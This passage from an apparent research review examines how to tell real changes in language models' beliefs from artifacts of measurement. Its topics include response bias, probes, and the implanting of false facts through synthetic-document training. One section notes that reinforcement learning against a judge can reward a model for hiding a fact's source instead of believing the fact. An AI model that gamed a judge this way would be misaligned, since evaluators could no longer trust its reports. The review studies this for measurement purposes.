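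The evidence against a common quantity comes mostly from studies of personality and values. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. An anxious person should agree with a forward item such as "I worry about things" and disagree with a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". A respondent with a response bias, a preference for one end of the scale whatever the item, will tend to answer both items the same way.

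Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, here expressed on that scale, and b the bias. Averaged over many items,

forward mean = θ + b

reversed mean = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the lines isolates the trait, and adding them isolates the bias:

θ = m + (forward mean − reversed mean) / 2

b = (forward mean + reversed mean) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4.5 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 3.5 and a bias of 1.0. Its score would have been 4.5 on a questionnaire with only forward items, and 2.5 after the usual recoding on one with only reversed items.

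The same equations show what drives the differences between respondents. If traits and biases are unrelated, the covariance of the two means is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. With enough items to make noise negligible, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. Their correlation r is therefore

r = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

and the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + r) / 2. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounts for 9% of the variance among people and 84% among models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

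Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive when Meyer and colleagues removed those models. Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general habit of agreeing with users can't explain the pattern. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but did not consistently reach human levels.

Bias can also make it look as if there is one latent quantity. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk, the average correlation between a scale's items fell almost linearly as its share of reversed items rose (r = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but the consistency disappeared on balanced scales. Bias could make four positively worded paraphrases of a claim agree equally well.

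None of the 16 prompts asked for the probability that the event was not real, and in the medical and Werewolf prompts the option to act always came first. A fixed preference for the first option or for high numbers would not matter much, because it would affect every case alike and end up in α_j. But if a dramatic transcript made the language model lean towards "yes" on everything, that leaning could show up as belief in the statistical model's estimates.

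Researchers can apply the reversed-item test to a factual claim by asking about the claim and its negation in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives 0.85 to "the standard oven temperature for a cake is 450°F" and 0.35 to its negation. The two add up to 1.20 instead of 1. If the bias is the same for both wordings, each answer is 0.10 too high, and the corrected belief in the claim is 0.75.

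### Change the question and the order changes

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about things language models do, such as hedging, refusing and adding unrequested detail, rather than about human personality traits. For the 240 direct items, each of 25 models rated how well a statement described it. For the 60 scenarios, it chose which of four replies it would give. Each model answered every item 30 times.

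When direct and scenario items covered the same behaviour, the correlation between the models' two scores averaged −0.067. A model that rated itself high on hedging was no more likely than others to choose the hedging reply. Changing only the scoring rule had almost no effect. In the seven models that returned token probabilities, the average of the sampled answers correlated at 0.999 with the probability-weighted average of the options. Each behaviour had only five scenarios, so the scenario scores may be unreliable, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, a strong common trait should still have produced a clearly positive one.

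The direct items were little better at predicting behaviour. People rated a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and these ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.09 on average. Only self-reported verbosity had a sizeable correlation with the ratings (0.40), and with 25 models that estimate is uncertain. On a factor for being adaptable and engaged, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models but at 0.18 with people's ratings. The evidence for this difference is a single test with p = 0.04, not corrected for multiple comparisons. If the difference holds up, self-reports and judge ratings could agree because both reflect an idea of a good assistant that is common to language models, so their agreement would not show that both measure the model's state.

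*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two rankings of ten values and five personality traits within each of eight open models. One ranking came from questionnaires, and the other from the probabilities each model assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions. Earlier raters had linked these replies to the values and traits. Two questionnaires on the same values or traits gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but questionnaires and reply probabilities agreed much less, at 0.11 to 0.31. A reply's probability also depends on its length and style, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length. When they rewrote questionnaire items to make the target trait less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent, so part of the original consistency probably came from recognising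 what each item was about.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values in 24 models, once from abstract comparisons (stated preferences) and once from choices in detailed dilemmas (revealed preferences). The agreement between the two rankings depended on whether a model could decline to choose. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons, excluding those answers. When the models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few firm choices were left for ranking the values. Forced choices can therefore produce a complete ranking even when a model has few settled preferences.

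### From people to models and from English to Spanish

Most of the questionnaires in these studies were developed for people, so using them on models assumes invariance between people and models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested this assumption with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They measured agreement with opposite statements as the gap between scores on the forward and reversed items after recoding, which is twice the bias b in the equations above. The gap was close to zero for people on average, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 points for the other two models. In a second test, the models answered a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. The five groups of items that appear in human data did not appear in any model's answers.

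That is a failure at the configural level, the most basic one, because the items don't group in the same way. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. A model's own answers could still have a common source, but the result shows that such a source wouldn't have the structure of human personality.

Language can have a similar effect. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the political axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about five pairs, although some models were so close together that a small shift could reverse their order.

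The broad pattern persisted with new translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Weeber and colleagues, who used 239 statements from voting advice tools in five European languages and found very few significant differences. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models that passed their robustness checks, which may partly explain the contrast. For a study of belief change, the language of the prompt is part of the channel, so it should stay the same.

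### Why the results can all be true

Meyer and colleagues compared models with one another, whereas Smolin and Wilder compared cases within one model. Suppose two models both hold beliefs of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 in three claims. One reports them 0.10 too low and the other 0.10 too high:

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent belief in both models | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| First model's self-report | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
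| Second model's self-report | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The models differ only in bias, and each model's reports still put the claims in the right order. In a study of one model, a constant bias is part of the channel offset.

A common quantity is also harder to detect in personality. Developers train most chat models to be helpful, calm and polite, so their traits may hardly differ. For example, all 25 of Contreras's models scored below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 on the direct items about deference. When traits vary less, bias accounts for a larger share of the variance. Under the formula for that share, biases with a standard deviation of 0.3 account for 90% of the variance when traits have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 10% when it is 0.9. Factual claims range from obviously false to obviously true, which leaves more room for differences in belief. A narrow range of traits is only part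 of the explanation, because the models in Meyer and colleagues' study also had more varied biases than people did.

Finally, a question about kidney disease includes evidence, such as the patient's age and blood pressure history, that is available in every prompt. A statement such as "I like to go to parties" comes with no comparable evidence for a language model to use. The model's answer may well depend on the format because there is no settled fact about the model that would determine it.

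Differences in bias between models can't account for the results of Song and colleagues or Mahajan and colleagues, because both groups ranked values within each model. For values, the several-states and response-format views remain serious options. For factual judgments that capable models express in text, the evidence favours one belief, or at least several that move together closely enough for one number to summarise them. Political and moral claims probably fall in between.

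### The same answer with a different future

One number may be too little even when all the channels agree on it. Imagine a coin with an unknown chance of heads. After k heads in n tosses, an ideal observer who began with no preference gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An observer who has seen one head in 2 tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 both estimate the probability of heads at 0.50. After 16 more tosses with 12 heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second's rises only to 33/58, or 0.57.

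*Same Answer, Different Future* calls the current prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence that the prediction is worth its weight. To measure the weight, the researchers gave models evidence with different proportions of heads, added m new tosses, and estimated how strongly the later answer depended on the old proportion (slope a) and on the new one (slope S). The weight is then

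w = m × a / S

For the ideal observer, a is n / (n + m + 2) and S is m / (n + m + 2), so w equals n, the number of earlier tosses. If a channel compresses every score by 30%, a and S both shrink by 30% and w stays the same. The weight doesn't depend on the channel slope, as long as that slope is constant.

Researchers gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 coin tosses either as a written-out sequence or as a count of heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat the two as the same evidence. The models treated the sequence as if it were worth 20 to 53 tosses and the count as if it were worth 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The researchers also compared sequences and counts that had led to the same estimate. In five of the six models that they ran on their own machines, the same 16 new tosses then moved one estimate 1.6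 to 2.5 times as far as the other, but which one moved further depended on the model. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the models treated the 64 tosses as if they were worth 58 to 67 in either form.

The channels also responded to different information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token probability of heads as the next outcome followed a sequence of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but hardly responded to a sentence that stated the probability (slope 0.01). The smaller models' explicit estimates generally followed stated rates and counts much more closely than sequences. This supports the several-states view for small models, at least in this artificial task. Larger models' estimates followed the sequence too, with slopes of 0.59 to 0.97.

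So even if researchers can convert perfectly between two channels before an event, they can't use that conversion to work out how far a belief should move. Suppose a study gives one copy of a model a transcript and another copy a summary of it, and both report a belief of 0.50. After both see the same counterevidence, the first copy's self-report is 0.43 and a judge's score for the second is 0.30. The researchers might blame the judge for the difference of 0.13, when in fact the summary had produced a less firmly held belief.

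## What do studies of belief change find when they read several channels before and after?

A mixed-channel comparison contains only two of the four readings that researchers need to tell a change of belief from a change of instrument. Several studies have collected all four for at least one pair of channels. With these, we can measure the update in each channel separately and check what a researcher would have concluded from only two of the readings.

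Two of these studies changed the model's context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had models debate, face persuasion or read at length. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models one new sentence at a time. The other four studies trained models further. Slocum and colleagues used documents about a false fact. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used documents about a model's supposed habits. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used documents about thousands of false facts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used short reactions to everyday events. The table lists the six studies in this order.

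| What changed the model | Channels | Read in both states? | Update in each channel | Would a mixed comparison mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (GPT-5) | Binary answer, 0–100 rating, action | All three | 54.7% of answers switched, 29.2 points, 40.6% of actions switched | Yes, in models whose answers and actions start at different levels |
| One new sentence (OLMo-2 7B) | One probability, average of five | Both | 20.0 points, 6.3 points | Yes, mostly in small models |
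| Documents about one false fact | Judged answers, standard probe, adversarial probe | The adversarial probe exists only afterwards | Large in the first two, dependent on the fact in the third | Yes, for implausible facts |
| Documents about a habit (Qwen3-14B, invented entities) | Sentence completion, judged replies, frozen probe | All three | +54, +57 and +5 points | Yes, if one of the two is the probe |
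| Documents about many false facts (Qwen3-8B) | One judge with two scoring rules, activations | All | +0.27, +0.24, and a weaker "false" signal | Yes, between the two scoring rules |
| First-person reactions (ten models) | Questionnaire, "I don't know" answers | The questionnaire | +14 to +24 points, and three to six times as many as after the opposite training | The two have no common unit |

### Answers, ratings and actions

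Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again. The debates and persuasion tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries and lasted up to ten rounds. In the reading test, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure and answered 51 political questions. To measure behaviour, the researchers had the model choose an action or a software tool, and GPT-5-mini judged which side the choice favoured.

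Which models appear easiest to influence depends on the channel. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet switched 24.9% of its binary answers, less than half GPT-5's rate, but 40.0% of its actions, almost the same as GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.1 switched more of its answers (44.4%) than its actions (23.9%). Geng and colleagues conclude that stated beliefs and behaviour often shift together but by different amounts.

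The most effective persuasion technique also depends on the channel. Of five techniques, appeals to values switched the fewest of GPT-5's binary answers (60.8%) but moved its ratings the furthest (35.6 points). Appeals to empathy switched more answers (65.7%) but moved the ratings the least (27.0 points). A binary answer changes only when a belief crosses the midpoint, so a move from 52 to 48 switches the answer but a move from 95 to 60 does not. Which technique was used made no detectable difference to actions.

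In the persuasion tests, binary answers changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A study that stopped early would therefore find a larger gap between answers and actions than one that continued.

Random sampling alone produces some movement, so none of these updates should be compared with a baseline of zero. Geng and colleagues count a change in rating as positive when it goes against the model's first answer. Suppose a model with no firm view rates a claim 40 half the time and 60 the other half, both before and after the conversation. Half the time, the two ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, and the formula records a move of 20 points away from the first answer. The average recorded move is 10 points, although the model's view has not changed. Its binary answers would also switch half the time.

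If a researcher recorded a model's answers before reading and its actions afterwards, any existing gap between the two would look like belief change. Before reading anything, GPT-5 took the conservative side in 21.6% of its answers and 21.4% of its actions, so the switch would have made little difference. The figures were 33.3% and 25.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 41.3% and 29.4% for Grok 4. Switching from answers to actions would have made Gemini appear to move 7.6 points and Grok 11.9 points towards the progressive side, even if they had read nothing. Most of the net shifts that the study attributes to reading are smaller than either gap.

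Even a change that appears in several channels may not be a response to evidence. Geng and colleagues replaced the 200 sentences most relevant to each of ten political questions with a placeholder. The rate at which Grok 4 switched its answers after reading the conservative texts stayed at 90%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the general framing of a long text affects the answers more than its specific information does. That framing could affect both answers and actions, so agreement between them would not show that the model was responding to the arguments.

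### One probability or five

Jhang kept the evidence fixed and changed only how models reported their beliefs. The items come from a dataset in which people wrote sentences to make a hypothesis about a scene more or less likely. For example, wet ground suggests that it has rained, but a water festival nearby weakens that inference. The model gave either a single probability or five probabilities with weights, from which Jhang took the weighted average. Each reading came from a separate conversation.

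Jhang measures movement as the average change in the direction that the sentence should push the belief:

movement = ½ [(p after strengthening − p before) − (p after weakening − p before)]

The earlier reading cancels, leaving half the difference between the two later readings. A constant offset between the formats also cancels. If the formats' readings still change by different amounts, the same evidence must affect those readings differently.

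| Model | Movement, one probability | Movement, average of five |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The format hardly matters for the strongest models but reduces the movement by more than two thirds in two of the small ones. OLMo-2 also moved in the wrong direction more often when it gave five probabilities (on about 40% of the sentences) than when it gave one (about 16%). A conversion formula could restore the average movement but not the direction of each update.

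The five-estimate format has the advantage of keeping more answers away from the ends of the scale. OLMo-2 answered within five points of 0 or 100 in 42.0% of cases when giving a single probability, and in 4.9% when giving five estimates. Jhang can't determine which format measures updating better, because the dataset shows which way each sentence should shift the answer but not by how much.

The scoring rule changes the measured update even when the replies are identical. For Gemma 4 31B, taking the highest-weighted of five estimates gives 0.6 points more movement than the single-probability format. The weighted average of the same five estimates gives 2.9 points less, and the unweighted average gives 7.0 points less. The order was the same in 14 of Jhang's 15 test configurations.

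Jhang also varied how the evidence was introduced, either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". The second wording reduced OLMo-2's movement by 4.8 points, while the change of format reduced it by 13.7. If researchers used single probabilities for facts and five estimates for hearsay, they would attribute an effect that comes mostly from the format to the model's distrust of hearsay.

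A smaller test with GPT-4o mini shows how switching formats could distort a before-and-after comparison. Over 150 identical prompts, the average of five estimates was 8.7 points lower than the single probability. With five estimates, the average movement after a new sentence was 13.2 points. If supporting and opposing sentences move the probability equally far, the gap before the new sentence is also 8.7 points. A study that asked for one probability before the sentence and five after it would then report a rise of 13.2 − 8.7 = 4.5 points for supporting sentences and a fall of 13.2 + 8.7 = 21.9 points for opposing ones, so the model would seem to give opposing evidence almost five times as much weight.

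### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Training on synthetic documents can produce much larger changes than a single sentence can. Slocum and colleagues wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, then used a separate model to turn it into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar documents. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model under study to predict the text of both, as in its original training. They compared this method with persuasive system prompts and with AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites the weights that link a subject to a fact.

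They define belief depth as the extent to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning a false baking temperature. Robustness is whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument. The third part is whether the model's activations represent the fact the same way they represent genuine knowledge.

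The results of the three parts differ most for prompting. Models with a persuasive system prompt used the false fact in related tasks, and a standard truth probe classified it as true. But the models often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it or when the researchers told them to answer from first principles. Models trained on documents usually held on to the fact. AlphaEdit did poorly on most measures.

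Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompted models don't genuinely believe the claim. But a debate also supplies new arguments, so a model that gives way may have held the belief weakly rather than not at all. Robustness is closer to the weight of a belief than to its current level. Researchers who used an ordinary question before the debate and a challenge after it would confuse weight with level.

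Document-trained models also gave conflicting readings on obviously false claims. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. A researcher who tested the belief with physics problems first and the error-finding task later would have concluded that the model had lost it, even though the weights were the same.

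To test the activations more strictly, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained an adversarial probe to separate true claims from false ones, with the implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on each topic after training it on the others. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It misclassified all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The standard probe had classified many of the less plausible claims as true.

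This difference is weak evidence of hidden disbelief. The adversarial probe exists only after the training, so it can't show how the belief changed. It may also respond to traces of the training. Synthetic documents use words for surprise unusually often, and one component of the probe responded to how normal a text seemed. A model could represent a claim as surprising and still treat it as true.

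### Real and invented entities

Nutter and colleagues examined beliefs that training was not supposed to change. Their documents described an AI system with a particular habit, such as promoting itself, and mentioned invented names such as Nexus Research. Training should make the model treat those names as real, but it should not change whether the model sees other things as real. These included real entities such as penicillin, famous fictional ones such as Harry Potter, and names that the researchers made up but never used in training, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

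They read these beliefs in three ways. In the first, the model completed sentences such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is", and the score was the probability of "real" relative to "fictional". In the second, the model wrote several replies to the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply treated the entity as real. The third used a truth probe that was fitted to the original model on unrelated facts and then left unchanged. The figures are averages over four versions of Qwen3-14B, each trained on documents about a different habit. The first two columns come from a sample of 40 entities in each class, so they are not exactly comparable with the third.

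| Entities | Sentence completion | Judged replies | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.3% → 91.5% | 99.7% → 98.5% | 76% → 60% |
| Made up, not in the training | 5.7% → 60.1% | 1.4% → 58.2% | 45% → 50% |

The gap between real and invented entities narrowed in all three channels, but the apparent cause differed. In the completions, the model started to treat invented entities as real and remained confident in real ones, while the probe mostly showed a loss of confidence in real ones.

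The probe's AUROC for separating real entities from fictional ones also fell, from 0.84 to 0.65. The frozen probe may no longer fit the model's representations, or the model may have begun to confuse the two classes, in which case even a perfect probe would have a lower AUROC.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B suggest that the probe's scale can change on its own. The gap between its scores for real and invented entities shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 points, but it ranked the entities almost as well as before, with AUROC falling only from 0.84 to 0.82. Belief in invented entities, as measured by completions, rose from 21.2% to 71.3%. The levels of the probe's scores are therefore poor evidence that the model stopped believing in real entities.

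Sentence completion has its own weaknesses. Nutter and colleagues tried 15 wordings on the original models and kept the seven that best separated real entities from invented ones. In Qwen3-14B, the best wording separated them by 93 points, while a rejected wording that began "In truth" did not separate them at all. In four of the seven, the two permitted completions together usually had less than 5% of the probability, so the score depends on how the model divides that small share between them. Selecting wordings for a large gap before training also makes a somewhat smaller gap likely afterwards, but probably not one 54 points smaller.

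The judged replies support the completions on invented entities, but many verdicts are missing because the researchers dropped those where the judge replied "unknown". For the trained Llama models, only 32% of the verdicts on invented entities remained, and 65.0% of these were "real". If the dropped verdicts counted as denials, the share of "real" verdicts would be about 21%.

Nutter and colleagues trace much of the damage to training a finished chat model. They propose grafting, which means training an earlier version of the model that hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant, then adding the resulting change in weights to the finished model. Grafted models believed in the intended names as strongly as directly trained models did, but believed in invented names much less. In Qwen3-14B, belief in invented names rose to 22.8% with grafting, compared with 60.1% with direct training.

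### A mixed comparison calculated from published averages

The study compares each channel only with itself, so the mixed comparison below is this report's own calculation. It uses the averages, in percentage points, for well-known fiction in the grafted Qwen3-14B models.

| | Before | After | Change within the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion (A) | 6.5 | 28.6 | +22.1 |
| Judged replies (B) | 0.9 | 8.1 | +7.2 |
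| Gap, B minus A | −5.6 | −20.5 | |

With completions before and judged replies after, the identity from the first section gives

8.1 − 6.5 = (8.1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 6.5) = 7.2 − 5.6 = +1.6

The apparent update is +1.6 points, and the artifact is −5.6 when judged replies are the reference. The 95% interval around the later reading runs from about 5 to 11, which includes the earlier reading of 6.5. A researcher would probably conclude that grafting did not affect the model's grasp of fiction, although readings rose clearly in both channels. If the researcher used the channels in the opposite order, the update would be 28.6 − 0.9 = +27.7, and they would report serious damage.

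If completions are the reference for the first comparison instead, the change is +22.1 points and the artifact is −20.5. The two artifacts differ by 14.9 points because the measured effect of the update differs by that much between the channels. A bridge sample from the original model would show the 5.6-point gap, but subtracting it would not reconcile a rise of 7.2 points with a rise of 22.1.

For entities that are plainly real, comparing one channel before training with another after it would show a change where each channel alone shows almost none. In the models trained without grafting, completions rose by 0.2 points and judged replies fell by 1.2, but comparing completions before training with judged replies after it gives a rise of 7.2. For invented entities, mixing these two channels makes little difference. The mixed comparisons give +52.5 or +58.7, depending on which channel is read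 first, and the separate channels give +54.4 and +56.8.

Scores from completions and judged replies had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 averages from different models, training stages and classes of entity. This supports the main finding that grafting does less damage than ordinary document training, but it doesn't make the two scores interchangeable.

### Training against the judge

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears between special tags in its prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tags, and then tested it on facts it had not seen. A judge counted an answer as a belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the tags or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the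 share of answers counted as beliefs rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Requiring that answers not cite the source greatly lowers the measured rate. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that followed the fact, with or without citing the source, rose from 0.30 before training to 0.57 after it. The share that followed the fact without citing the source rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Both measures show a clear increase, of 0.27 and 0.24. But if a researcher used the first measure before training and the second after it, the rate would go from 0.30 to 0.32, and the training would seem to have failed.

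The researchers then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when the judge found that it acted on the fact and did not mention the tags. The belief rate rose further and, in some tests, matched that of models trained on a single fact. But a model can earn this reward either by believing the fact or by learning to hide the fact's source. If it learns to hide the source, the judge's channel has a higher offset after training and is no longer invariant across occasions.

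*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* acknowledges this problem and adds a reading that was not part of the reward. The researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to the original model. This is a linear map that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They used it to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared while a model was answering. In the original model, a false fact in the tags produced a strong signal. In the trained model, a false fact produced about as weak a signal as a true one, both before and after reinforcement learning.

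A weak signal could also mean that the lens had stopped working, but two checks make this less likely. In models trained on one false fact, the lens still flagged other false facts. In the tag-trained models, false statements outside the tags produced a stronger signal than the same statements inside them.

The lens therefore supports the claim that document training made the model stop marking these facts as false. It provides much less evidence about reinforcement learning, because the signal was already at the level of true facts before that stage. The signal had little room to fall, so it could not show whether the later rise in the belief rate came from deeper belief or better concealment.

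Results under pressure were mixed. After reinforcement learning, the model kept its claim more often when a user told it to reconsider, but did slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact. Models trained on the single fact were more robust in both tests. If reinforcement learning had deepened the belief as much as the judge's scores suggest, we would expect the model to improve on both.

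### Beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on things that someone with a certain belief might say, none of which state the belief itself. The training data are a few hundred first-person reactions to events such as a late bus, each written as someone with one of six beliefs would react. These are the beliefs that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their three opposites.

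The first channel is a questionnaire with 96 situations, each followed by six replies, one for each belief. The model's choice is the reply to which it assigns the highest probability after an adjustment for length, so it doesn't write anything. The researchers left out the kinds of items that resembled the training data and looked at five other kinds, such as items about how a person copes or explains events. On these, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%.

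Because this reading uses token probabilities, the trained models might just favour replies worded like the training data. Wu and colleagues found that the effect remained when they controlled for similarity in meaning between the replies and the training text. When they described the belief in the prompt instead of training it, the same control removed almost the whole effect. A rise in the questionnaire score can therefore mean different things after prompting and after training. The measure also did not fully separate related beliefs. Models trained on the belief that they are unlovable increased their choice of "worthless" replies by 13.7 points, but of "unlovable" replies by only 9.5.

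The second channel is behaviour on unrelated factual questions. Models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable responded "I don't know" to questions they had been able to answer correctly about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. This compares two trained models rather than one model before and after training, so it doesn't give a separate update for either belief.

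This result complicates measuring factual beliefs before and after training, because a model that has learned to express doubt may answer "I don't know" about a fact it still represents as true. If researchers count that answer as a lack of belief, the model will seem to have lost knowledge. If they drop such answers, they face the same selection problem as with the refusals in Slocum and colleagues' study.

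## How can a study separate belief change from instrument change?

The simplest way to rule out a change of instrument is to use the same channel before and after the event. When researchers can't do that, they need another way to estimate what the later channel would have shown before the event. The table lists the main designs, roughly from strongest to weakest, with A as the channel used before the event and B as the channel used after it.

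| Design | What it identifies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel in both states | The change on that channel's scale | The event did not alter the channel |
| Two channels in both states | The change on each scale, and the gap between the channels before and after | The event left at least one channel unaltered, and neither reading disturbs the other |
| A bridge sample, with A and B in one state | A formula that converts A into B, and so the average change | The formula also holds in the other state and for the propositions under study |
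| Unchanged control propositions, with A before and B after | The gap between the channels at the controls' level of belief | The event did not affect the controls, and they started at the same level as the targets |
| Bounds on the gap | A range for the change | The gap lies within the chosen limits |

### One channel in both states

In the example from the first section, the self-report rises from 0.68 to 0.76 and the probe from 0.55 to 0.65, so either channel alone shows the rise in belief. To get such a result, researchers have to keep the prompt, scale, scoring rule and sampling settings the same, though the details depend on the channel. They also have to keep the model version the same, unless the event is further training, which changes the weights.

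For a self-report, the researcher can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, as Martorell and Bianchi did. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) used this method in Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being voted out. After each public message, every surviving agent answered questions about the other players in a copy of its conversation. The researchers searched 113,794 messages in the original conversations for traces of the questions and found none. They also compared games with and without the questions. The Mafia side won 84 of 120 games with questions and 89 of 120 without, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +7 percentage points, so this comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

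Discarding a branch protects the rest of the conversation from reactivity, but the question can still influence its own answer, so the wording should be identical both times. The later branch should also leave out the earlier answer, because a model with "0.68" in its context may stay close to that number to be consistent. One answer per state is too few. When Karpov and colleagues asked the same question five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. Researchers can average the answers from several fresh branches in each state.

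When researchers read a belief from token probabilities, they should keep the final question and the rescaling the same each time and record the total probability of the permitted answers. If the total probability of "Yes" and "No" falls from 0.60 to 0.05, the rescaled score depends on a much smaller part of the model's distribution, even if the score hardly changes.

If a judge scores the texts, researchers should keep the early ones so that one fixed version of the judge can score early and later texts blind and in random order. The blinding fails if an essay mentions the debate that preceded it, so the essay prompt should include an instruction not to refer to earlier conversation. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes a similar procedure for human raters in testing programmes, called trend scoring, in which new raters rescore old answers. The answers have not changed,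 so any shift in their average score comes from the raters.

A judge that runs on a company's servers may change without notice. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. In a later test, rescoring 20 fixed essays revealed four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Calibrating each version on essays with human scores reduced a spurious decline from 133 points to 0.1. Averaging repeated scores from one judge made the scores more stable but did not remove the judge's bias.

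Researchers using a probe should read the same layer at the same position in the same text, and report results from both the frozen and refitted probes. They should also report the reference statements' scores on the frozen scale, which show how far the references moved.

### Reversed wordings and stable propositions

A single channel can still drift, and reversed wordings help detect one kind of drift. Contreras cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which changes such as reversing the response scale or reordering the options gave the same model nearly opposite personality profiles. Averaging a claim's score with one minus its negation's score, as in the reversed-item test described earlier, removes any bias that raises both answers equally.

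In the running example, the self-report for the negation starts at 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.52. Two different events could raise the score for the claim to 0.76:

| | Before | After, if the belief rose | After, if the model became more agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Negation | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Corrected score | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

A study that asked only about the claim would report +0.08 in both cases. The correction doesn't detect a change of slope, though, because a stretched scale widens the gap between the two answers just as a stronger belief does.

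Propositions that the event gives no reason to reconsider can reveal a change of slope. For example, a study about baking temperatures could include claims about rivers and chemical symbols, with beliefs spread from low to high. A change of offset would move all their readings by the same amount, while a change of slope would spread the readings out or draw them together. The claims need to be difficult enough to leave some doubt, or the readings will all lie near the ends of the scale.

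Researchers can also keep the proposition the same and vary the event. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model drops an implied belief after a follow-up that cancels it. For example, if someone asks "Do you need help with anything?" and hears that a third person was looking for help with a task, the reply suggests that the asker could do that task. In the control conditions, the follow-up either strengthens this belief or is a random remark that leaves it unchanged. If a model's confidence falls by the same amount after all three follow-ups, the cancellation explains little of the fall.

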